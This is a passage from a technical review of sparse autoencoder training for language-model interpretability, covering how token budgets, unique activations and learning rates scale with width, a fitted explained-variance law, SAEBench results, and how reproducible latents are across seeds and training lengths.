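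The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also has to fall as width grows. The largest learning rate at which training still converged shrank as 1/√n, so an autoencoder with eight times as many latents needed steps 2.8 times smaller. The smaller steps may explain much of the 3.9-fold increase in training tokens. If the weights had to move equally far at both widths, the smaller steps alone would require 2.8 times as many tokens.

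The best learning rate also depends on the goal. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for minimizing error with a fixed amount of compute. Templeton and colleagues found that the best rate fell as a power law as compute increased, and they extrapolated this trend to choose rates for their largest SAEs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which sends each activation to one of several smaller SAEs, adopted the 1/√n rule. Gao and colleagues also tried several schedules that lower the rate during training, but these did not consistently reduce the number of tokens needed to converge.

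They also point out that the number of training tokens can't grow more slowly than the number of latents forever, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would shrink towards zero. The exponent must therefore eventually rise to about 1. It could stay very slightly below 1, because an infinitely wide TopK SAE with their starting weights would reconstruct perfectly before training, but they don't expect this to matter at realistic widths.

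It is hard to predict when the exponent will change from the average number of firings per latent. With an exponent of 0.65, this average falls as n^−0.35, where n is the number of latents, so it falls tenfold when there are about 720 times as many latents. Latents for rare features would run short of examples much sooner.

Both exponents are rough. Gao and colleagues call the individual fits noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tested only widely spaced learning rates and the number of tokens needed for convergence depends on the learning rate. Their widest SAE, with 16 million latents, never reached convergence, so it doesn't test the trend.

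Zaher and colleagues used the GPT-4 exponent to check whether the SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained for long enough. Those with 16k latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with 1 million latents on 16 billion. By that exponent, 64 times as many latents need 14.9 times as many tokens. If the narrow SAEs needed all 4 billion tokens, the wide ones needed about 60 billion and got roughly a quarter of that. But if the narrow SAEs had converged after 1 billion, the wide ones needed only 15 billion, so 16 billion was enough.

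### Repeated and unique activations

An SAE can train on the same activations more than once. Gao and colleagues trained some of their comparison SAEs on GPT-2 Small with eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, but did not study how repetition affected the results.

Koriagin and colleagues separately varied the token budget N, which includes repeats, and the number of unique activations U. The number of passes is N/U.

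Extra passes over the stored activations give training more chances to fit the features present in them, but can't add a missing feature. The chance that a feature is missing falls with U, the number of unique activations, in the same way that the chance of a rare latent never activating falls with sample size. If tokens are independent, a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has a 61% chance of being missing from 5 million unique activations, 14% from 20 million and 0.03% from 80 million. These chances are higher if the feature clusters in a few documents.

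Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on web text, again at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with an average of 32 active latents. They used the four widths described earlier, from 16k to 128k, and token budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion. For each combination of width and budget, they tried eight values of U, from the whole budget down to 1/128 of it, for a total of 96 training runs. They measured explained variance on a million tokens that were not in any training set.

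Training repeatedly on a very small set of activations gave worse reconstruction than training on new ones. With the 128-million budget, an SAE with 16k latents explained 58.0% of the variance after 128 passes over 1 million activations, compared with 63.9% after a single pass over 128 million. Extra width barely improved reconstruction with so few unique activations. SAEs with 32k and 64k latents explained 58.7% and 58.6% of the variance after the same 128 passes, compared with 66.1% and 66.5% after a single pass over 128 million.

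### When more unique activations stop helping

For each width and budget, Koriagin and colleagues looked for the smallest tested number of unique activations that brought explained variance within half a percentage point of the best. The table gives the best explained variance and that number for each budget.

| Latents | Best EV, N = 128M | Best EV, N = 640M | Best EV, N = 1.28B | U needed, N = 128M | U needed, N = 640M | U needed, N = 1.28B |
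|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 8M | 20M | 20M |
| 32k | 66.1% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 16M | 40M | 40M |
| 64k | 66.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 16M | 80M | 80M |
| 128k | 67.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 16M | 80M | 160M |

The paper gives each requirement as a range from the number in the table to twice that number, the next size tested. The number needed to bring the score within half a point of the best is probably below that range. At 16k latents and 1.28 billion tokens, for example, 20 million unique activations were enough and 10 million were not, so the threshold is between the two.

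Narrow SAEs had almost stopped improving by 640 million tokens. Doubling that to 1.28 billion added less than 0.1 points at 16k and 32k latents, but 0.35 points at 64k and 0.9 points at 128k. Gao and colleagues also found that wider SAEs take longer to converge. These results suggest that 4 billion tokens may have been more than enough for the narrow Gemma Scope SAEs, although they have a different design and reconstruct a different model's activations.

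Repeating activations clearly helped. An SAE with 16k latents explained at least 64.8% of the variance after 64 passes over 20 million activations, compared with 63.9% after one pass over 128 million. It did better with less than a sixth as many unique activations because it had ten times as much training. Repetition also did better in the same comparison at 32k and 64k latents.

Until an SAE is close to convergence, its quality depends at least as much on total training as on the number of unique activations. Koriagin and colleagues overstated the role of unique activations in an earlier abstract, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where they wrote that quality depends mainly on their number. In the later version of the paper, they more carefully describe a plateau beyond which additional unique activations bring little benefit.

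Training on only the number of unique activations in the table would reduce storage by a factor of 8 to 64, and the 24 SAEs tested showed no sharp drop in any *SAEBench* score at that number.

### How the requirement grows with width

With the largest budget, the number of unique activations needed doubles each time the width doubles, staying at about 1,200 per latent. Since 32 latents fire on each activation, the average latent fires on about 40,000 unique activations at every width.

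This growth rate is uncertain because the tested values of U were a factor of two apart. The real requirement could be anywhere from 10 to 20 million at 16k latents and from 80 to 160 million at 128k, so an eightfold increase in width could raise it by as little as 4 times or as much as 16 times. If the growth is a power law, its exponent is between 0.67 and 1.33.

The result also depends on how close an SAE has to come to the best score. Koriagin and colleagues repeated the calculation with the 640-million budget and three tolerances.

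| Latents | Within 0.25 points | Within 0.5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 40M | 20M | 20M |
| 32k | 80M | 40M | 20M |
| 64k | 80M | 80M | 40M |
| 128k | 160M | 80M | 40M |

At this budget, the number of activations needed grew only two to four times when width increased eightfold. But the 128k SAEs were still undertrained, which lowered their best score and made it easier to come within half a point of it. For a new SAE, 1,200 unique activations per latent is a starting point for choosing a training set rather than a fixed ratio.

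### Other layers, models and kinds of text

Koriagin and colleagues also varied the layer, the language model, the sparsity rule and the text, always with 32k latents. At layers 5, 15 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, explained variance rose quickly with the number of unique activations, then levelled off at different values. TopK SAEs on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

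The sparsity rule made no difference to the number of unique activations needed at layer 15 of the Llama model. With a budget of 640 million activations, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all came within half a point of their best scores with 40 million unique ones. Those best scores were 68.0%, 68.1% and 76.3%. The JumpReLU SAE used about 100 latents per token instead of 32, so its higher score doesn't show which rule is better. Even with about three times as many active latents, it needed no more unique activations than the other two.

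The type of text made a small difference. The researchers trained and tested SAEs on mathematical text and on Python code, again using 640 million activations for training.

| Text | U = 20M | U = 40M | U = 80M | U = 640M | U needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.2% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 80M |
| Python code | 70.8% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 40M |

At 40 million unique activations, the code SAE was 0.36 points below its score without repeats, within the tolerance of half a point, and the mathematics SAE was 0.65 points below, just outside it. Because of this small difference, mathematics appears to need twice as many unique activations as code. Each SAE was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, so these tests don't show how well it reconstructs other kinds.

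Every check used the same width, so none of them shows whether the number of activations needed grows with width in the same way at other layers or in other models.

### Counting repeats at a discount

To describe all 96 runs with one formula, Koriagin and colleagues convert repeated activations into an equivalent number of new ones. They adapted the method from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which studied language models trained on the same text several times. The first pass counts in full, and the rth repeat is worth e^(−r/R\*) of a pass over new activations. The constant R\* determines how quickly this value falls. When r equals R\*, a repeat is worth 37% as much as the first pass.

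If training makes R repeats after the first pass, so that R = N/U − 1, adding up their value gives the effective number of activations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

With only a few repeats, N_eff is close to the full token budget. With very many repeats, it levels off at U × (1 + R\*), and further passes provide almost no benefit.

R\* was smaller for wider SAEs. The fitted formula gives about 24 for 16k latents and 8 for 128k, so unlimited repetition helps at most as much as having 25 times as many unique activations for the narrow SAE and 9 times as many for the wide one. Letting R\* vary with width fitted the data much better than using one value for all widths, even after penalizing the extra constant. For comparison, language models gain from repeated text up to about 16 passes, after which the benefit falls off very quickly.

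### The law and a worked example

The full law subtracts two penalties from a ceiling:

$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}, \qquad R^* = c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

Here D is the width. The first penalty comes from having too few latents and the second from having too little data. The fitted constants are:

| E∞ | A | α | B | β | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.486 | 0.440 | 0.477 | 103.3 | 0.526 |

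These constants reproduce the measurements only if D is in thousands of latents and N_eff is in millions of activations. If both are entered as plain counts, both penalties almost vanish and the formula gives about 76% for every SAE in the grid.

Take an SAE with 64k latents that trains on 80 million unique activations until it reaches a budget of 1.28 billion.

1. It makes 1,280 / 80 = 16 passes, so R = 15.
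2. R\* is 103.3 × 64^−0.526, or about 11.6.
3. N_eff is 80 × [1 + 11.6 × (1 − e^(−15/11.6))], or about 753 million. The 1.2 billion repeated activations are worth about 673 million new ones.
4. The width penalty is 0.328 × 64^−0.486 = 0.043, and the data penalty is 0.440 × 753^−0.477 = 0.019.
5. Explained variance is 0.760 − 0.043 − 0.019 = 0.698, or 69.8%.

If all 1.28 billion activations were new, the formula would give 70.2%, close to the best measured score of 70.3%. With 40 million unique activations, it gives 69.3%, 0.9 points below the result without repeats. The smallest sufficient size under the formula is therefore 80 million, which matches the measurements.

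### Where the law fits badly

Across all 96 runs, the formula's typical error was 0.48 points, about as large as the tolerance used to define the requirement. The predicted requirement matched the measured size in six of the twelve combinations of width and budget, and was the next size up in the other six. To check the formula, Koriagin and colleagues fitted it to only the smallest and largest budgets and used it to predict the results for 640 million tokens, with a typical error of 0.31 points.

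The formula is less accurate for wide SAEs with little training. When the researchers fitted it to the three narrower widths, it predicted the results for 128k latents well at 1.28 billion training tokens but less well with fewer tokens.

This is probably because the formula treats the two penalties separately. When all activations are new, the data penalty is the same at every width, so going from 128 million to 1.28 billion tokens should improve every SAE by 2.9 points. The measured improvement was 1.4 points at 16k latents and 4.7 at 128k. For the 128k SAE trained on 128 million tokens, the formula gives 68.5%, but the measured value was 67.3%. The formula might fit better if wider SAEs needed more data to reduce the data penalty.

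All the main runs have an average of 32 active latents, so the constants may not apply at other sparsity levels. The peak learning rate was also the same at every width, whereas the 1/√n rule would make it 2.8 times smaller at 128k latents than at 16k, so a rate that suits the narrow SAEs might be too high for the wide ones. Koriagin and colleagues lowered the rate almost to zero by the end of each run, which should reduce this effect.

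They also trained only one SAE for each setting. This is probably not a serious problem for explained variance. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a note from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that two SAEs trained with identical settings differed by only about 0.01 points.

### Why the two growth rates can both hold

Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for convergence grew more slowly than width, roughly as width to the power 0.65. In Koriagin and colleagues' Llama experiment, the number of unique activations needed grew almost in proportion to width. These results are compatible because Gao and colleagues counted every activation presented before the error stopped falling, while Koriagin and colleagues counted how many different activations an SAE needed to come close to its best score. A wider SAE can need 3.9 times as much training and 8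 times as many unique activations if training makes fewer passes over them.

Suppose an SAE with 16k latents converges after 640 million tokens and needs 20 million unique activations. If the tokens to convergence grow with width at the GPT-4 exponent, and the unique activations needed grow in proportion to width, the requirements at other widths are as follows.

| Latents | Token budget | Unique activations | Passes |
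|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 640 million | 20 million | 32 |
| 128k | 2.5 billion | 160 million | 15 |
| 1 million | 9.6 billion | 1.3 billion | 7 |
| 34 million | 91 billion | 41 billion | 2 |

This is only an illustration, since it combines results from different models and extends them far beyond the tested widths. It shows that both rules could hold at widths up to that of the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. At about 330 million latents, the number of passes would fall to one. Beyond that, the number of unique activations would exceed the total number, which is impossible, so at least one of the rules would have to change. This is a version of the limit that Gao and colleagues describe.

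The growth rates may also be closer than they look. With a budget of 1.28 billion, the fitted law predicts a score half a percentage point below the score without repeats at about 35 million unique activations for 16k latents and 93 million for 128k, which is roughly proportional to the square root of width. However, the law fits the 16k SAEs poorly at this budget, so it isn't a reliable correction to the table. An experiment with more closely spaced values of U and several training runs per setting could show whether the requirement grows in proportion to width.

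### Inputs that training leaves out

Koriagin and colleagues identify the plateau from average error on text like the training text. But longer training can increase an SAE's error on inputs left out of training, relative to its error on ordinary inputs. chanind-goodfire tested this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on everything except special tokens and the first token of each text. In Gemma, activations at the start of a text have about 14 times the norm of ordinary ones. The table shows the ratio of each SAE's reconstruction error on the omitted tokens to its error on ordinary tokens.

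| Latents | 114M tokens | 227M tokens | 455M tokens | 909M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 8 | 15 | 33 | 147 |
| 131,072 | 20 | 40 | 51 | 568 |
| 524,288 | 270 | 304 | 5,508 | 2,286 |

The ratio generally rises with both width and training length. These SAEs were trained with part of the optimiser's state stored as 8-bit numbers to save memory, which made errors on the omitted tokens about 23 times larger in a separate test at 32,768 latents. SAEs trained at full precision would probably have much smaller ratios, but even at full precision the ratio rose from 2.8 at 32,768 latents to 17 at 131,072. When first tokens are left out of training, it is therefore better to leave the model's activations at those positions unchanged when inserting reconstructions.

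Ghosh and colleagues compared training lengths and found that a stable reconstruction score doesn't mean the latents have settled. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained over many passes on only 12,288 different activations, had almost no latents in common between runs.

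## How training length affects feature quality and reproducibility

An SAE's reconstruction can be close to its final level while its latents are still changing. Ghosh and colleagues measured both by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million.

They trained SAEs on residual-stream activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, using four designs: ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 latents, except on Qwen, where all had 65,536. The ReLU SAEs used six L1 penalty strengths, and the others used a target of 80 or 160 active latents. The researchers trained each of the 60 resulting combinations at all four budgets. For the shorter runs, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations the model produced.

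### How long the short runs were

The paper is unclear about what it varied. It says that every budget used the same number of training steps, but also that training used each selected activation only once. These statements cannot both be true, because at 2,048 activations per step, one pass over 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps and one pass over 5 million takes about 2,400. The appendix also lists a 5,000-step warm-up during which the sparsity penalty rises to full strength, and a 2,400-step run would end about halfway through it.

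Among the ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma, the reference with a penalty of 0.06 has a published L0 of 84, and the one with half that penalty has an L0 of 271. If the 5-million run had ended with the penalty at half strength, its L0 should have been closer to 271, but it was 83. The short runs therefore seem to have finished their warm-up, either because it was shorter than the appendix states or because training took more steps than one pass allows.

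If the short runs did reuse their activations, the study varied the number of unique activations rather than the length of training. The results would then address the same question as the experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, who kept the token budget fixed and trained repeatedly on a smaller set. The appendix doesn't resolve the contradiction, so the budgets below are best read as amounts of data.

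### Scores at 5 million and 500 million activations

Ghosh and colleagues ran the *SAEBench* tests on every SAE. The table shows how much higher the 500-million references scored on Gemma than SAEs trained on less data, averaged over 12 ReLU settings and four BatchTopK settings. Higher scores are better on every test, and an asterisk marks a difference with p < 0.05.

| Test | ReLU, vs 5M | ReLU, vs 50M | BatchTopK, vs 5M | BatchTopK, vs 50M |
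|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005\* | +0.002\* | +0.007\* | +0.002 |
| Single-latent classification | +0.018\* | +0.004 | −0.022 | −0.006 |
| Freedom from absorption | −0.098\* | −0.030\* | −0.032 | −0.055 |
| Automated interpretability | +0.020\* | +0.006 | +0.032\* | +0.003 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | +0.007 | +0.003 | −0.055 | −0.034 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | +0.001\* | 0.000 | −0.023 | −0.018 |
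| RAVEL | +0.016 | +0.005 | +0.024\* | +0.009 |
| Unlearning | +0.009 | −0.008 | +0.060 | +0.047\* |

RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes. The unlearning test measures whether suppressing latents linked to a topic removes the model's knowledge of that topic while preserving its other knowledge.

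Most of these differences are small, and the researchers trained each setting only once. Of the 48 comparisons (including the 25-million runs), seventeen passed the 0.05 level, when two or three would by chance. Some of the effects are therefore real, but a single asterisk is weak evidence that a particular difference is.

Loss recovered makes the short runs look better than they are because its scale is compressed. With 65,536 latents and a target of 80, the BatchTopK SAE recovered 98.0% of Gemma's loss after 5 million activations and 99.0% after 500 million, so the short run raised the model's loss by about twice as much as the long run did.

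Half of the ReLU settings on Gemma also made reconstruction easy. With 16,384 latents, the two weakest penalties left about 900 to 1,400 latents active per token, in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Some of the ReLU SAEs for Pythia-160M used about 2,000 active latents to reconstruct a 768-dimensional vector, so it is unsurprising that 5 million activations were enough for those. The BatchTopK results, with 80 or 160 active latents, are a better guide to how the SAEs people use in practice would behave.

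Automated interpretability scores improved with more training data. On Gemma, most of the improvement came early in training, while on Pythia-160M the scores kept rising. The BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and a sparsity target of 80 scored 0.69 at 5 million activations, 0.74 at 50 million and 0.78 at 500 million.

Ghosh and colleagues call TPP "remarkably insensitive" to the amount of data. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, this is partly because the scores were already close to zero, at most 0.03. The score of a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and a target of 160 went from 0.104 to 0.153, then to 0.113 and 0.060, a large relative change with no clear direction.

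Results on RAVEL and unlearning varied even more between settings. One JumpReLU SAE's unlearning score rose from 0.04 to 0.31 with more data, while the score of a ReLU SAE of the same width fell from 0.15 to 0.03. The paper's RAVEL scores for Pythia-160M, nearly all between 0.48 and 0.50, are best ignored because the benchmark supports this test only for Gemma models, according to the paper's limitations section.

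### What more training makes worse

Absorption is the clearest case of a score that worsens with more data. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the reference SAEs did significantly worse than those trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations. Ghosh and colleagues conclude only that more data does not systematically reduce absorption, but their results for wide SAEs support the stronger claim that more data makes it worse. This table shows results for SAEs with 65,536 latents and a target of 80 active latents.

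| Model | Design | Freedom from absorption, 5M | 50M | 500M | SCR, 5M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | JumpReLU | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
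| Qwen3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

As training went from 5 million to 500 million activations, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs got worse on both the absorption and spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests, but Matryoshka SAEs did not. With a target of 160, SCR fell in the same four cases, although most of the damage from absorption came after 50 million activations. SCR fell much less for the 16,384-latent versions on Gemma. On Pythia-160M, the absorption scores followed the same pattern, but the SCR scores were erratic.

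Making an SAE wider has much the same effects, probably because a wide SAE starts with few specialised latents and gains more as training continues. Each new one can take over part of a general latent's role, so an undertrained wide SAE behaves like a narrower one. The single-latent classification scores on Qwen also fit this explanation. With a target of 160, they fell from 0.74 to 0.65 for BatchTopK and from 0.72 to 0.62 for JumpReLU.

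Undertraining now looks like an unlikely explanation for the poor SCR scores of wide SAEs in *SAEBench*. These SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, and up to that point more data lowered their scores. Nobody has shown what happens with more than 500 million tokens.

The experiments of Koriagin and colleagues support the same conclusion for absorption. In their *SAEBench* tests of SAEs with 16k, 32k and 64k latents, single-latent classification barely changed and automated interpretability stayed high, but absorption rose with the number of unique activations at 32k and 64k latents. Longer training can't be the cause, because every SAE had the same budget of 640 million tokens. A larger set of activations contains more rare features, which may give the SAE more specific latents that absorb general ones.

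Automated interpretability scores also levelled off later than reconstruction, at 40 million unique activations for 16k latents and 160 million for both larger widths. Explained variance levelled off with between a quarter and half as many activations, and interpretability improved only modestly after that.

### Choosing which activations to keep

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a carefully chosen set of activations works better than a random one of the same size. They used farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already picked. The resulting set covers unusual activations well but doesn't reflect how common each kind is.

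On Gemma, the method tended to select long activation vectors. Their average length was 29% above normal when the researchers kept 1% of the data and 19% above when they kept 10%. Random selection left the average unchanged.

SAEs trained on randomly sampled activations reconstructed better at every budget than those trained on activations chosen by farthest-point sampling. At 5 million activations on Gemma, their average loss recovered was 0.020 higher for ReLU and 0.023 higher for BatchTopK. Their scores on spurious correlation removal (SCR) were also higher, by 0.064 for ReLU and 0.090 for BatchTopK. But farthest-point sampling gave better automated interpretability scores in 79% of the matched comparisons across all models and designs.

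That advantage may come from sparsity, since sparser SAEs usually get better interpretability scores. A BatchTopK SAE uses a fixed threshold after training, and a threshold set on long vectors is too high for ordinary ones. With a target L0 of 80, the SAE trained on 5 million activations from farthest-point sampling had an L0 of only 51 in testing.

The 50-million runs with 16,384 latents allow a rough comparison of the two ways of selecting data at equal sparsity. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on randomly sampled data scored 0.835 at an L0 of 80 and 0.778 at an L0 of 160, so linear interpolation gives 0.809 at an L0 of 116. The SAE trained with farthest-point sampling had that L0 and scored 0.811. The two methods were therefore about equally good here, and random sampling is the safer choice because it reconstructs better.

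### Matching latents one to one

Two SAEs can have similar scores but different latents. To compare the latents, Ghosh and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every direction in a short run and every direction in the reference. They then used Hungarian matching, an algorithm that pairs each latent with exactly one partner to maximize the total similarity.

Suppose each SAE has two latents, with these similarities:

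| | Reference latent 1 | Reference latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Short-run latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both short-run latents are closest to reference latent 1, but only one can be matched to it. Pairing the two first latents scores 0.90 and leaves a pair that scores 0.10, for a total of 1.00. Hungarian matching instead pairs each run's first latent with the other run's second, for a higher total of 1.65. One-to-one matching keeps a reference latent from being counted as the match for several short-run latents, which would exaggerate how much of the reference the short run had recovered.

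The researchers matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately. A latent has what they call counterpart agreement if both matchings give it the same partner. They count it as shared only if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so even latents that meet this stricter standard can differ considerably.

| Model | Design | Agreement, 5M | 25M | 50M | Shared, 5M | 25M | 50M |
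|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 76% | 83% | 85% | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 67% | 80% | 83% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 70% | 79% | 82% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 66% | 81% | 85% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 74% | 78% | 80% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 47% | 65% | 69% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

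The share of closely matching latents was still rising quickly at 50 million activations, when most *SAEBench* scores were already near those of the reference. For the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, two-thirds of latents had an agreed counterpart at 5 million activations, but only 2.2% were shared. Matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.45, whereas about 0.02 is typical for random directions in a space this large, so the latents were related to their counterparts but not yet close to them.

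The totals depend strongly on the choice of 0.7 as the threshold. For the BatchTopK SAE on Qwen at 50 million activations, 73% of latents pass a threshold of 0.3, 49% pass 0.5 and 18% pass 0.7.

Three matched pairs of latents, from Gemma ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million activations, give some idea of what the similarity scores mean. In the pair with similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. In a pair between 0.4 and 0.6, the short-run latent responded to medical words and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair below 0.2, one latent was described as responding to the word "average" and the statistics around it, and the other to mathematical formatting. Three examples are too few to set a similarity threshold, but they show that counterpart agreement alone doesn't justify giving two latents the same label.

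### Did the runs start from the same weights?

In two of the three matched pairs, the latents have the same index in both SAEs (2,782 and 1,507). An SAE's latents have no natural order, so this would almost never happen in runs with independent starting weights. The short runs and their references probably started from the same weights, although the paper doesn't say so.

If the two runs started from the same initialization, counterpart agreement may partly reflect that. A latent that has moved only a little from its starting direction will resemble the latent with the same index in the other run, in both encoder and decoder, regardless of what either has learned. This would explain why many latents have an agreed counterpart but few have a close one. The pair with a similarity below 0.2 is one of the two pairs with matching indices.

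Starting both runs from the same weights could also inflate the stricter measure. If a latent dies early in both runs, its weights stop changing, so they could be almost the same in each run and the latent would count as shared. The ReLU results are consistent with this. On Qwen at 5 million activations, about a third of latents pass a threshold of 0.3 for both ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. More than half of those also pass 0.7 for ReLU, but only about one in thirty does for BatchTopK. ReLU SAEs could also produce this pattern by learning common features quickly. Removing dead latents before matching would help separate the two explanations.

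Ghosh and colleagues match each short run to a single 500-million run but don't report how many latents two 500-million runs would share, which makes the figures harder to interpret. A BatchTopK SAE's 28.9% would be far below the overlap between two such runs if they shared 90% of their latents, but close to it if they shared only 35%.

### Why more data might not settle the latents

The paper also proves a theorem about when an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will end up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. As the total amount of data grows, the two sets of directions converge under four conditions:

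1. Both runs use the same design and the same loss.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations.
3. Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
4. Every solution with the lowest loss has the same latents, apart from their order.

Random sampling satisfies the second condition. The fourth is an assumption about SAEs that may well be false. In the earlier spelling example with k = 2, a pair of latents that mixed "starts with S" with "short" reconstructed every word as well as the clean pair did. When solutions tie like this, training on more data does not favor any of them, and the starting weights may determine which one the SAE learns.

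The theorem therefore explains how reconstruction can converge when the latents don't, but it doesn't predict how many latents two runs will share after training on any finite number of activations, such as 50 million.

### Different seeds, different latents

A random seed is a number that determines an SAE's starting weights and, often, the order of its training data. Ghosh and colleagues cite three earlier results on how the seed affects SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different latents. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the latents remain similar, even across language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces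 that do recur across seeds.

A subspace can recur without any of its latents recurring. Suppose one run has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another run has these:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

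The directions within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same space. No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two runs have no matching latents. The runs only divided the same space along different axes, but counting matched latents would suggest that they had found unrelated features.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* has more detailed evidence from eight training runs on a small model, Pythia-70M, each with a TopK SAE at layer 3 and another at layer 4. The SAEs had 16,384 latents with k = 32 and trained on 200 million activations. Six runs had different starting weights. The other two had the same starting weights but received the data in different orders.

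At layer 3, all eight SAEs explained 89.1% of the variance, differing by less than 0.05 points, but their latents were much less alike. When the author rewrote each decoder direction from one seed as a combination of a few directions from another, a single direction was enough in only 20% of cases.

The runs still contained much of the same information about how the model works. For each run, the author calculated how strongly every latent at layer 3 affects the score of every latent at layer 4, and tried to predict one run's table of effects from another's. A perfect prediction would score 1, and predicting no effects would score 0. Pairing latents one to one scored 0.22, while using combinations of a few latents scored 0.57. This suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between seeds comes from runs dividing the same structure among their latents differently.

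Two runs can also disagree about which latents are active on a token. For the latents active in the first run, the combinations scored 0.85 when they could use all of the second run's latents, but only 0.47 when they could use just the active ones. Much of this drop came from latents that narrowly missed the top 32. Restoring the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%.

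For the two runs with identical starting weights, the corresponding drop was 0.34, almost as large as the 0.38 between different seeds. This is only one pair of runs on a very small model, but it suggests that data order alone can change which latents fire. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable on the same data, but the latents still depend on the arbitrary choice of seed and data order.

### Aligned training

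One way to make latents more reproducible is to reduce the number of equivalent solutions that training can reach. Brzozowski and Chung do this with aligned training, which keeps the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. To test whether this helps, they trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on Gemma 2 2B's layer 12 activations from 50 million tokens. For each latent in one SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the other, then averaged these similarities.

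With 65,536 latents and k = 20, aligned TopK SAEs were more similar to each other than ordinary ones were throughout training, and the difference appeared early. Brzozowski and Chung plot the improvement but don't quantify it.

Their measure is more lenient than Hungarian matching, because several latents can have the same nearest neighbour. Aligned training may also score higher partly because it nearly eliminates dead latents. Latents that died at random starting positions have no close counterpart in a run with another seed, so removing them would raise the average even if the live latents were no more reproducible than before. Comparing only live latents would show how much of the gain remains.

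Brzozowski and Chung argue that archetypal SAEs, another design that its developers present as more stable, appear stable because the runs began from the same starting point. The match rates of Ghosh and colleagues may be inflated for the same reason.

In ordinary SAEs, the dot product predicts whether a latent will recur better than it predicts whether the latent is interpretable. It had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a second SAE. Researchers can calculate it without a second training run, so they could use it to set aside the latents least likely to recur, but not to confirm that any particular latent will recur.

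### When a short run is enough

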